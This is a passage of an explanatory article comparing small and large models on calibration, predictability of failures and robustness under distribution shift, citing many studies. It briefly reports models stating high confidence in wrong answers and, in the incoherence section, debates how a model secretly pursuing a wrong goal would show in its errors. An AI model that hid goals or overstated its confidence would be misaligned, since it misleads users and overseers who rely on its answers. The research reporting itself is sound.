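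In a post about this work, OpenAI said that a small model can more easily identify its limits. For example, a small model with no ability in Māori can say that it can't answer a question in the language, while a model with some ability has to estimate how reliable its answer is. On this view, a model doesn't need to be large or accurate to be well calibrated.

The models in Shen's study didn't do what the argument shows a small model could do. The smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, which is worse than random guessing, and still stated high confidence. The argument also works best for subjects on which a model has no information. A small general model has a little information about many subjects, so it often has to make the harder judgment as well. A model trained for one narrow job might have a clearer boundary, but only if its training included questions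 outside that job and taught it to decline them.

More capable models aren't always more restrained either. The reasoning models in Michael and colleagues' test were better calibrated, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, *AbstentionBench*, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' own test, most refusals were on questions about the exact wording of well-known texts, which the models usually refused on copyright grounds. A count of refusals can therefore overstate how often a model refuses because of uncertainty.

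## Whether a model's failures can be foreseen

A confidence score can flag a doubtful answer only after the model has given it. Developers and buyers often want to know beforehand how a model will behave. They may want to predict any of four things:

- how well a model will perform on average, before anyone trains it
- whether a second training run would produce a model that behaves the same way
- whether a model will give the same answer when someone repeats a question
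- which particular questions it will get wrong.

A model can be predictable in one of these ways but not another. For example, a model that always gets the same tenth of questions wrong is repeatable, but its users can't foresee its failures unless they know which questions those are.

### Forecasting average performance

Developers can forecast a language model's average performance quite accurately by training smaller models first. They usually forecast its loss, the penalty for predicting the next piece of text badly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when training data is plentiful, loss falls with the number of parameters, N, according to a power law:

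loss ∝ N^(−0.076).

Increasing a model's parameters tenfold multiplies its loss by about 0.84, whether the model grows from 10 million parameters to 100 million or from 1 billion to 10 billion. The results lie on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and a developer can extend that line to predict the loss of larger models. OpenAI used a similar method for GPT-4 in 2023, predicting its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

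A single line fits both small and large models, so small models aren't more predictable in this sense. Their advantage is that they cost little to train, so a developer can build one and test it instead of relying on a forecast.

### Skills that appear abruptly

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a good forecast of it doesn't show which tasks a model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which models scored close to chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. For example, GPT-3 models scored near zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, so tests of only the smaller models would not have predicted the improvement.

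Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵, which rises from 3% to 33% to 77% as p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%. A test that accepts only exact answers therefore shows almost no progress and then a rapid climb, even though the model improves steadily at individual digits. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two metrics that give no partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the jump became a smooth improvement.

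This helps a developer, who can forecast p and calculate the rest. But a user who needs the right total gets no benefit from four correct digits, so the jump is real for them. Some jumps also remain under smoother metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the metric gave partial credit. A smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text, so the threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed number of parameters.

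Performance can also get worse as models get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) presents 11 tests on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, over at least part of the size range. A larger model therefore may not keep every skill of the smaller one it replaces.

### Training the same model again

Training normally starts from random parameter values and presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Changing the seed produces a different model from the same design and training data.

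Average performance usually changes little when a model is retrained with a different random seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training followed much the same course across sizes and seeds, except in a few outlying runs.

Individual answers vary more. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained several sizes of BERT, an early language model, to test whether the largest was better on every example. Its overall accuracy was 2 to 10 percentage points higher than that of a much smaller version, but after they allowed for the randomness of training, it was still worse on at least 1% to 4% of examples. The variation between fine-tuning runs also increased with model size. This supports the popular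 belief that small models are more predictable, although the largest BERT has only about 340 million parameters.

In a study by Bui and colleagues (2025), models with the same accuracy but different seeds could disagree on as many as 70% of individual predictions. Two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The limit is 70% if each model is wrong 35% of the time, and 10% if each is wrong 5% of the time. It is therefore lower for a larger model that is more accurate, even if its training is noisier.

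Differences between random seeds may also explain why some skills seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks many times on artificial tasks. At some sizes, the runs split into a group that learned the skill and a group that didn't. The chance of learning it rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one network per size could have seen a sudden jump.

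Most buyers never retrain a model, but the variation matters to them when a supplier does, because tests of the old version don't show which answers have changed in the new one.

### Asking the same question again

A trained language model can also answer the same question differently each time, because it usually picks each token at random using the probabilities it has calculated. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) ran 12 models three times each on a medical assessment task. Most were highly accurate whenever they completed the task, but several that looked excellent on one run failed completely on another. A buyer who tested each model only once could have chosen one of the inconsistent ones.

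Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this kind of inconsistency. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if its answers vary but their average is right.

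Consider one yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly with probability p. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is p, which is 1 − p short of perfect. This gives

- squared bias = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p
- error incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

On a single question, then, error incoherence equals the model's accuracy. A model that improves from 10% to 40% on a hard question makes a third fewer errors, but its error incoherence quadruples. Across many questions, researchers divide the total variance by the total error. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore score differently. A model that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest scores 0, while one that is right half the time on every question scores 0.5.

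Hägele and colleagues used this calculation for a programming test, in which a model's code passes or fails a series of checks. For multiple-choice questions, their main results use a version that can handle probabilities for several options:

average error = KL(right answer, average prediction) + average of KL(average prediction, each prediction).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. The average prediction is a geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiating, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 90% on one run and 50% on another. The average prediction is then 75%, the bias term is 0.29, the variance term is 0.11 and the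 error incoherence is 28%. A version based on the Brier score produced similar results.

### Error incoherence in small and large models

Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of size using Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 30 times, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, using this as a measure of difficulty because models made more mistakes on questions that took longer.

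Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the same general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models' errors did not become less consistent with size on the hardest ones.

The yes-or-no example suggests why difficulty matters. On a hard question, a small model may be wrong nearly every time, while a larger one may find the answer on some runs, which makes it more accurate but less consistent. On easy questions, a larger model can be both more accurate and more consistent. Suppose a small model gets each of ten easy questions right 80% of the time, while a large one always gets the same nine right and the tenth wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to 10%, and error incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.

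The length of a model's reasoning was a better predictor of error incoherence than the model's size. Even among attempts at the same question, those with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others but much less consistent.

The study also included an experiment with tiny transformers, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, trained to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from many starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. These networks always chose the most probable next token, so each would take the same path every time from the same starting point. The variance came from using different starting points, so it is a poor guide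 to whether a chatbot will repeat its answer.

Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. When Hägele and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Small models cost less to run, so their users can more easily average many answers. But if a model is right only 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote over many answers will almost always be wrong.

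### The dispute over what incoherence shows

The study drew strong criticism. Its abstract emphasized that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but critics pointed out that error incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the comparisons. It fell in four of the five difficulty groups for Gemma 3 on general-knowledge questions.

They also objected to the name, because a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while an excellent model whose few errors are random counts as incoherent. A small model's consistent errors also don't mean that it is pursuing a wrong goal, since it may lack the ability to answer. Another critic questioned the finding that longer reasoning is less consistent, even when the comparison is between attempts at the same question. A question may have only one plausible answer that a short argument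 can support but several that long arguments can, so the inconsistency could come from the question and not the model.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it. He said the measure describes the composition of a model's errors, not how many it makes or how consistent its successes are. He defended the study's relevance to safety by arguing that a model secretly pursuing a wrong goal would fail consistently, so its errors would appear as bias. He also said he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to future systems. On size, he argued that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings, and that greater intelligence doesn't consistently reduce it. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent" in the revised post.

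That description fits the evidence better than the original emphasis did. The rise was clear only in the experiment with tiny transformers and in a survey in which 11 people ranked animals, organizations, AI models and well-known humans by intelligence or by coherence. Neither measured how consistently language models of different sizes answer a question. The tests that did measure this give no general reason to expect more consistent errors from a smaller model, except perhaps on questions that are too hard for it.

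### No safe region of easy questions

Even a perfectly consistent model is hard to rely on if nobody knows where it will fail. People often expect a model to fail on hard questions and trust it with ones that look easy. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this approach by comparing the errors of GPT, Llama and BLOOM models with how difficult people found the questions. The tasks included addition, unscrambling words and science questions.

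Questions that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But in every range of easy questions, even the larger models with more post-training made some mistakes that people didn't spot. Much of the improvement was on difficult questions instead.

Early models often avoided a question by changing the subject or giving no real answer. Larger models with more post-training avoided fewer questions, but they also gave plausible wrong answers more often. Suppose an early model answers 20 questions out of 100 correctly, avoids 60 and gets 20 wrong, while a later one answers 60 correctly, avoids five and gets 35 wrong. The later model gives three times as many correct answers, but also almost twice as many wrong ones. People who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly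 unreliable*, Wout Schellaert concludes from this that human supervision is not the solution.

Larger, further-trained models became more predictable in one respect, because their answers depended less on how someone worded a question. Wording still affected their answers to some questions at every level of difficulty.

The study supports part of the popular belief, but it doesn't show that parameter count caused the whole change. The newer models were larger, but they also had more post-training, which teaches a model to attempt an answer. A small chatbot with similar post-training might also answer when it should decline. As the previous section described, even very small current chatbots state high confidence in answers that are mostly wrong.

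The models in the study are now old. When the study appeared, Zhou and colleagues published examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problems persisted but not how common they were.

### What people expect a model to get right

People also judge a model by what they have already seen it do. If a new colleague solves a hard algebra problem, we can reasonably assume that they can add, but the same assumption can fail for a language model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such inferences across 79 tasks. Participants learned how a model had done on one question and judged how it would do on another.

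The inferences were consistent enough for a computer to predict them, so the researchers could estimate which questions people would trust each model to answer and score it on those questions alone. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose for them.

A capable model's successes encourage people to use it more widely, including on questions where it fails. A weaker model makes visible mistakes early, which discourages people from relying on it. So the weaker model's advantage may come from its users' caution rather than from its errors being easier to predict. In that case, the advantage would disappear if users trusted the small model because they had heard that small models are safe.

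### Predicting failures from what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues have since developed ADeLe, a more systematic way to forecast failures (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). They rate each question on 18 scales of demand, from 0 for none to 5 or more for very high. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.

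Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for mathematics. Written rubrics with examples define the levels. GPT-4o used these rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and on a sample, its ratings agreed closely with a consensus of five people.

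The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate this, they used only questions that demanded no more on any other scale than on the one being measured, so that, for example, a failure in logic would not lower the estimate of a model's knowledge.

Comparing the two sets of ratings shows whether a model is likely to fail a question, and why. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. The profiles also show that small models can be expected to do poorly on questions that need specialized facts, because knowledge scores depended mostly on size. Training to reason at length improved logic, mathematics and social understanding, even in a model with 7 billion parameters.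 Zhou and colleagues also found that gains in ability tapered off between the two largest models of each family they examined.

### Whether larger models' failures are easier to predict

For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each language model. Each predictor takes a question's 18 ratings, plus a score for how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the model will succeed. The table shows how well the predictors separated successes from failures, measured by AUROC, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The researchers tested them on new questions from tasks seen in training, on unseen tasks, and on entire benchmarks left out of training.

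| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 21.6% | 78.5% | 73.3% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 37.8% | 81.3% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 billion | 46.3% | 82.0% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 90 billion | 64.5% | 86.0% | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 68.3% | 87.0% | 84.3% | 81.8% |
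| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 35.3% | 78.1% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 81.3% | 79.0% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 14 billion | 69.8% | 82.8% | 80.8% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 74.8% | 84.1% | 81.2% | 70.3% |

Contrary to popular belief, the larger Llama models' failures were easier to predict on all three tests. The distilled models showed the same trend on familiar and new tasks, but their scores on new benchmarks were flat across model sizes.

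Zhou and colleagues suggest that the weakest models are harder to predict partly because the collection contains few questions easy enough for them. Guessing probably matters too. A model that doesn't know the answers to a set of four-option questions will still get about a quarter right, and which ones can't be predicted from a rating of difficulty. But question format doesn't explain the whole trend, because when the researchers removed the scores for guessing, unusualness and amount of work, the figure for familiar tasks still rose from 77.1% for the smallest Llama model to 85.9% for the largest.

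When the questions come from an unfamiliar benchmark, reasoning training may matter more than size for how predictable a model's failures are. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model have similar accuracy, but the Llama model's failures were 7 points easier to predict. The gap was almost 13 points between the largest Llama model and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, which both have about 70% accuracy. The two families also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The researchers think their strongest reasoning models were harder to predict partly because the collection has too few questions that are difficult for those models.

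The predictions are useful but far from certain. In its announcement, *ADeLe*, Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is probably an AUROC for familiar tasks, where the 2025 paper reports 88.2% and 87.0% for these two models. On new benchmarks, they scored 82.6% and 81.8%. AUROC does not measure the share of forecasts that were right.

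Some unpredictability would remain even with better ratings. Zhou and colleagues point out that many language models' outputs vary between runs even when the models are set to choose the most probable token, and that two wordings of a question can receive the same ratings but different answers.

The predictors themselves are evidence for small, narrow models. The researchers also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to read each question and predict whether another model would succeed. It did about as well as the predictors that used ratings on familiar tasks, but it averaged 69.2% on new benchmarks, while they averaged 74.7%. Even a formula with 19 weights and a constant averaged 71.0% on the new benchmarks. The formula fits on a page, but it needs GPT-4o, a much larger general model, to rate each question first.

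## Accuracy on data unlike the training data

Developers usually test a model on examples from the same collection as its training data. In use, the data may come from different cameras or hospitals, or be written in a different style, and the model's accuracy usually falls. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Accuracy under distribution shift depends more on the variety of a model's training data than on its number of parameters, and fine-tuning the model for a narrow job can lower that accuracy.

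### Shortcuts

A model can pass its test by using a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. Waterbirds, a standard test for this problem, pastes pictures of land birds and water birds onto backgrounds from other pictures. In the training images, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a network can get most labels right from the background alone.

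Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained an ordinary image classifier on these pictures. It labeled 88.8% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 32.2% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Guessing would score about 50%, so the classifier was relying more on the background than on the bird. Shortcuts in real data are harder to see. A classifier that looked for tumors in tissue samples scored 95.2% on those from the three hospitals that supplied its training data and 78.3% on those from a fourth, possibly because laboratories stain their slides differently.

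Ordinary training encourages shortcuts. Once a network can label most of the images from their backgrounds, its training penalty on those images is close to zero, so further training on them does little to teach it what the birds look like. It can then memorize the few exceptions one by one. An ordinary test doesn't expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simplified kind of model, that relying on a shortcut can even improve accuracy on data like the training data.

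A larger network could be more or less accurate than a smaller one on data unlike its training data. It has room to learn the bird as well as the background, but also to memorize more exceptions.

### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on ordinary test data is usually more accurate under a shift as well. To find out whether a model copes with the shift better than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, researchers calculate its effective robustness:

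effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from ordinary test accuracy.

The prediction comes from a line fitted to the results of many standard models. Suppose standard models that score 70% on ordinary photographs score 50% on sketches, and each extra point on photographs comes with 1.2 extra points on sketches.

| Invented model | Photographs | Sketches, predicted | Sketches, actual | Effective robustness |
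|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Large | 85% | 68% | 68% | 0 points |
| Small, trained on more varied pictures | 70% | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The large model is the best choice for someone who needs to label sketches. But its advantage on sketches is exactly what we would expect from its higher accuracy on photographs, so its size gave it no extra resistance to the shift. The third model did gain some extra resistance from its varied training pictures.

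Researchers stretch both accuracy scales before fitting the line, because accuracy can't rise above 100%. They convert each accuracy to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

In 2020 and 2021, Rohan Taori, John Miller and their colleagues found that many kinds of image classifier, large and small, fell close to such a line on many shifts, so few had much effective robustness. The best-known exception was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web. One version of CLIP and an older classifier both scored about 76% on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, but on sketches of the same objects CLIP scored about 60% and the older model 25%.

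*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang et al., 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness, including the amount of training data, its variety and the use of captions. It found that variety was the main cause and that the others contributed little or nothing. It did not test the number of parameters, but smaller versions of CLIP were also well above the line. Li and colleagues suggest that such gains may be less impressive than they look, because sufficiently varied training data leaves few inputs that are really new to the model.

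### Where the line breaks

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that choosing the model with the best ordinary accuracy can be a mistake for a large share of cases under shift. They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using images from four collections, and tested them on a fifth. Across all the new images, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift had a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match). But on a subset of about three quarters of the images, the correlation was −0.60, so models with better ordinary scores tended to do worse.

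Replacing one model with another can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for a group that includes most patients. Suppose a new hospital has 1,000 patients, and the replacement lowers accuracy from 70% to 68% for 750 of them but raises it from 60% to 90% for the other 250. Overall accuracy rises from 67.5% to 73.5%.

The researchers used a program to search for images that reversed the pattern. Several checks make it less likely that such a search would always succeed. They chose the images using one set of models and measured the correlation on another, and the reversal remained even when the two sets had different architectures. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong. The selected subset was also medically distinct, with more patients who had certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

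The largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation covered about half of a collection of online comments, a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs and only 6% of a set of drawings and paintings. The models differed in architecture, pretraining and training settings as well as size, so the study doesn't show that larger models were the ones that failed. It does weaken the argument for large models that whatever raises accuracy on data like the training data will also raise it on other data.

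*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, which Salaudeen also co-wrote, argues that the line results partly from how researchers build their tests. Many popular tests don't include the kind of shift that makes a shortcut harmful, so a model that depends on a shortcut loses no accuracy on them.

It is also difficult to predict how accurate a model will be in a new setting. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets to compare ten methods of estimating a model's accuracy on new data without knowing the right answers. Most methods worked well on artificial disturbances such as blur but generally failed on natural shifts, such as a change of camera location. A buyer still has to collect and label some examples from the place where the model will be used.

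### When larger networks rely more on shortcuts

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that making a model larger can reduce its accuracy on some groups of data. The researchers enlarged networks well beyond the size needed to label every training image correctly. Average accuracy on new images improved, but accuracy could fall for groups that were rare in the training data, such as water birds pictured against land.

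Their explanation is that large networks tend to learn whichever solution requires memorizing the fewest examples. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training pictures, the background matches the bird in 950, and the bird is too unclear to identify in 100. A network that relies on the background has to memorize 50 exceptions, while one that relies on the bird has to memorize 100, so a large network tends to rely on the background. A network too small to memorize the 50 exceptions gets them wrong if it relies on the background, so if training gives them extra weight, it does better by learning about the bird.

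Giving the exceptions extra weight doesn't solve the problem for a large network, because the network still has only 50 of them to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding data worked better. If the developer keeps only 50 of the pictures with a matching background, 100 pictures remain. A network that relies on the background must still memorize 50 exceptions, but one that relies on the bird now has to memorize only about 10.

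*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* points out that Sagawa and colleagues' result concerns training that gives minority groups extra weight, so it doesn't show that size has the same effect in ordinary training. Their experiments also used only two image datasets.

In other experiments, enlarging a network had little effect. Li and colleagues trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, and tried several training settings for each. Size made no difference to the results on Waterbirds or the tumor images. On satellite photographs, the 101-layer network did better than the 50-layer one, but going to 152 layers didn't help further. None of the networks was pretrained, and the range of sizes was narrow, with the largest having little more than twice as many parameters as the smallest.

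Changing what the network learned to do made a much larger difference. Li and colleagues trained generative classifiers, which learn what the inputs in each category look like and then choose the category that best fits a new input. Such a model has to account for the whole image, so it can't rely on the background alone. On Waterbirds, it scored 79.4% on the worst combination, compared with 32.2% for the ordinary classifier. The generative image model was also about 15 times as large as the smallest ResNet, but size can't explain a similar result on text, where the two models had the same design and number of parameters. When classifying online comments as toxic or not, the generative model scored 61.4% on the worst group and the ordinary one 35.7%. However, the generative model's ordinary accuracy was lower, at 79.8% compared with 91.4%.

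More parameters didn't always help the generative classifiers either. Larger classifiers did better on the satellite photographs and the comments, but on the tumor images from a new hospital, a small classifier did better than one with 5.5 times as many parameters.

### When larger networks hold up better

Larger models do better on other tests. In the study by Zimmerli and colleagues described earlier, larger image classifiers made fewer mistakes on blurred, recolored and redrawn pictures. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with more than 40 classifiers. They used an image generator to alter pictures in 14 ways, such as adding snow, fog or a cartoon style, at increasing strengths. The table shows their results for five sizes of DeiT-3, from about 22 million to 630 million parameters. The score is the rise in the model's error rate divided by the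 rise for AlexNet, so lower is better.

| DeiT-3 version | Relative rise in error |
|---|---|
| Small | 0.747 |
| Medium | 0.758 |
| Base | 0.610 |
| Large | 0.574 |
| Huge | 0.582 |

The three largest versions did better than the two smallest, but performance improved little beyond the large version. Dünkel and colleagues warn that part of the benefit comes from larger models' higher accuracy on unaltered pictures. In the invented example, that part would move a model along the line rather than above it.

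Pretraining had a larger effect than size. Among models with the same architecture and number of parameters that differed only in pretraining, scores ranged from 0.636 to 0.926. The best of these models was pretrained on the same ImageNet images as the worst, but without their labels.

*CNS-Bench* also suggests that generative classifiers are not a general remedy. On snow and cartoon pictures, one lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy, while two ordinary classifiers lost 5 to 7. The results may differ from those on Waterbirds because snow mostly hides or clutters the object, whereas in Waterbirds a shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

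In medical imaging, the benefit of size can run out quickly. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested 12 models pretrained on tissue images, with about 80 million to more than a billion parameters, and two ResNets for comparison. They kept each model fixed and trained only a final layer for each of four tasks, such as detecting tumors. They then altered the images in 11 ways that could occur in a clinic, such as changes in staining, focus or compression. A program searched for the most damaging version of each alteration at each strength, so this part of the study is closer to a deliberate attack than to everyday variation.

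The correlation between a model's size and its robustness ranged from 0.15 to 0.55, depending on the task. Robustness improved modestly from small to medium models and leveled off at about 300 to 600 million parameters. The models with more than a billion parameters did no better and sometimes worse. Two of the four models that consistently ranked highest had no more than about 300 million parameters, as did the weakest pathology models. This suggests that design and training data explain more of the difference in robustness than size does.

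Yajnik and colleagues also grouped similar images and tested each model on groups left out of its training. Every model did worse on these groups. The medium and large pathology models lost about 7 points of AUROC on average, while some older or smaller models lost as many as 36. Across all the tasks, the correlation between size and performance was only 0.22, which could be due to chance. The pathology models did better overall than the ResNets, so broad pretraining within one medical field seems to help. The researchers didn't retrain the networks themselves, so the results might differ for a hospital that fine-tunes a whole model on its own images.

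The effect of size is uneven outside image classification too. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five types of network that predict how physical systems such as waves and fluids change over time, each in three pretrained sizes. The medium and large versions usually did better than the small one, but they did worse in 25% of comparisons. Errors rose most when a system changed faster or slower between frames than in the training data, reaching seven or eight times their usual level in the worst cases.

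Very large training datasets don't remove shortcuts either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures, including one from Meta with 11 billion parameters and one from the Qwen family with 7 billion, and found that they relied on misleading associations. Fine-tuning them on examples of many different shortcuts improved their accuracy on shortcuts they had not seen before. As with CLIP, the variety of the training data helped, and accuracy on the new shortcuts rose as the examples covered more kinds. However, accuracy on pictures without a shortcut fell.

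### Small specialists and large general models

A small fine-tuned model can beat a large general one on data like its training data. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a model with 110 million parameters classified reports of political conflict better than general models 100 to 6,000 times its size. A buyer also needs to know how accurate the small model is on reports from other sources.

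*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with models that classify social-media posts as expressing joy, sadness, anger or fear. The researchers used ten datasets in five languages. They fine-tuned a small model on each dataset, tested every resulting version on all ten, and compared the results with those of general models that had no training for the task. The score in the table weights each emotion equally and runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

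| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small specialist, fine-tuned on the same dataset | About 270 million | 0.717 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a general model from OpenAI | Unpublished | 0.706 |
| Strands Decider, trained to choose between options | 2 billion | 0.669 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, a general model | 2 billion | 0.571 |
| Small specialist, fine-tuned on a different dataset | About 270 million | 0.553 |

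The specialist scored about as well as GPT-6 Luna on familiar data but 15 points (0.15) lower on unfamiliar data. The near tie on familiar data is an average of very different results. On the largest dataset, the specialist scored 0.778 and GPT-6 Luna 0.563, but on a set of German posts, GPT-6 Luna led by 0.854 to 0.712. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that either model could outscore the other by more than 20 points on a new dataset, even if the developer first fine-tunes the specialist on it.

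A second specialist did better than the first on unfamiliar data. Before the researchers fine-tuned it, this model had already learned from real emotional posts in 19 languages, while the first had learned from text written by language models. Its lead is further evidence for using varied, realistic training data. Across its eight test datasets, it scored 0.690 on familiar data and 0.596 on unfamiliar data, compared with 0.680 for GPT-6 Luna. It scored 0.616 without the researchers' fine-tuning, so fine-tuning it on a dataset other than the one it was tested on slightly lowered its score.

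Some of the specialists' losses may come from differences in labeling rules rather than a weaker understanding of emotions. Each dataset has its own rules, and a specialist learns them along with the task. A model fine-tuned on one dataset often did best on the same collection in another language, which suggests that changing the source and labeling rules reduced accuracy more than changing the language. GPT-6 Luna would also have an unfair advantage if its training data included these public datasets, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did.

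Being a general model did not by itself guarantee better accuracy on unfamiliar data. Qwen3.5-2B did barely better than the first specialist and worse than the second. Its score also depended on how the researchers worded the question, typically varying by about 7 points between four wordings, compared with about 1 point for GPT-6 Luna.

This comparison changes both size and specialization, so it can't show which of them caused the losses. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) separates the two by testing Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, both with and without fine-tuning. The models chose between listed options. Adding a wrong option that nearly duplicated another one cut the small model's accuracy from 73.3% to 59.3%, but the large one's only from 91.1% to 89.7%. The table shows accuracy on three unfamiliar kinds of question.

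| Questions | 0.6 billion, original | 0.6 billion, fine-tuned | 4 billion, original | 4 billion, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking requests | 18.4% | 19.2% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Financial posts | 27.6% | 38.2% | 60.2% | 59.5% |
| Academic subjects | 43.4% | 46.5% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Size mattered far more than fine-tuning here. The large model was already about 18 points more accurate on ordinary questions, which accounts for some of its advantage, but its lead grew to 30 points with the near-duplicate option and to about 37 points on the banking requests. This is some of the better evidence that extra parameters help on data unlike the training data, though it covers only two model sizes from one family.

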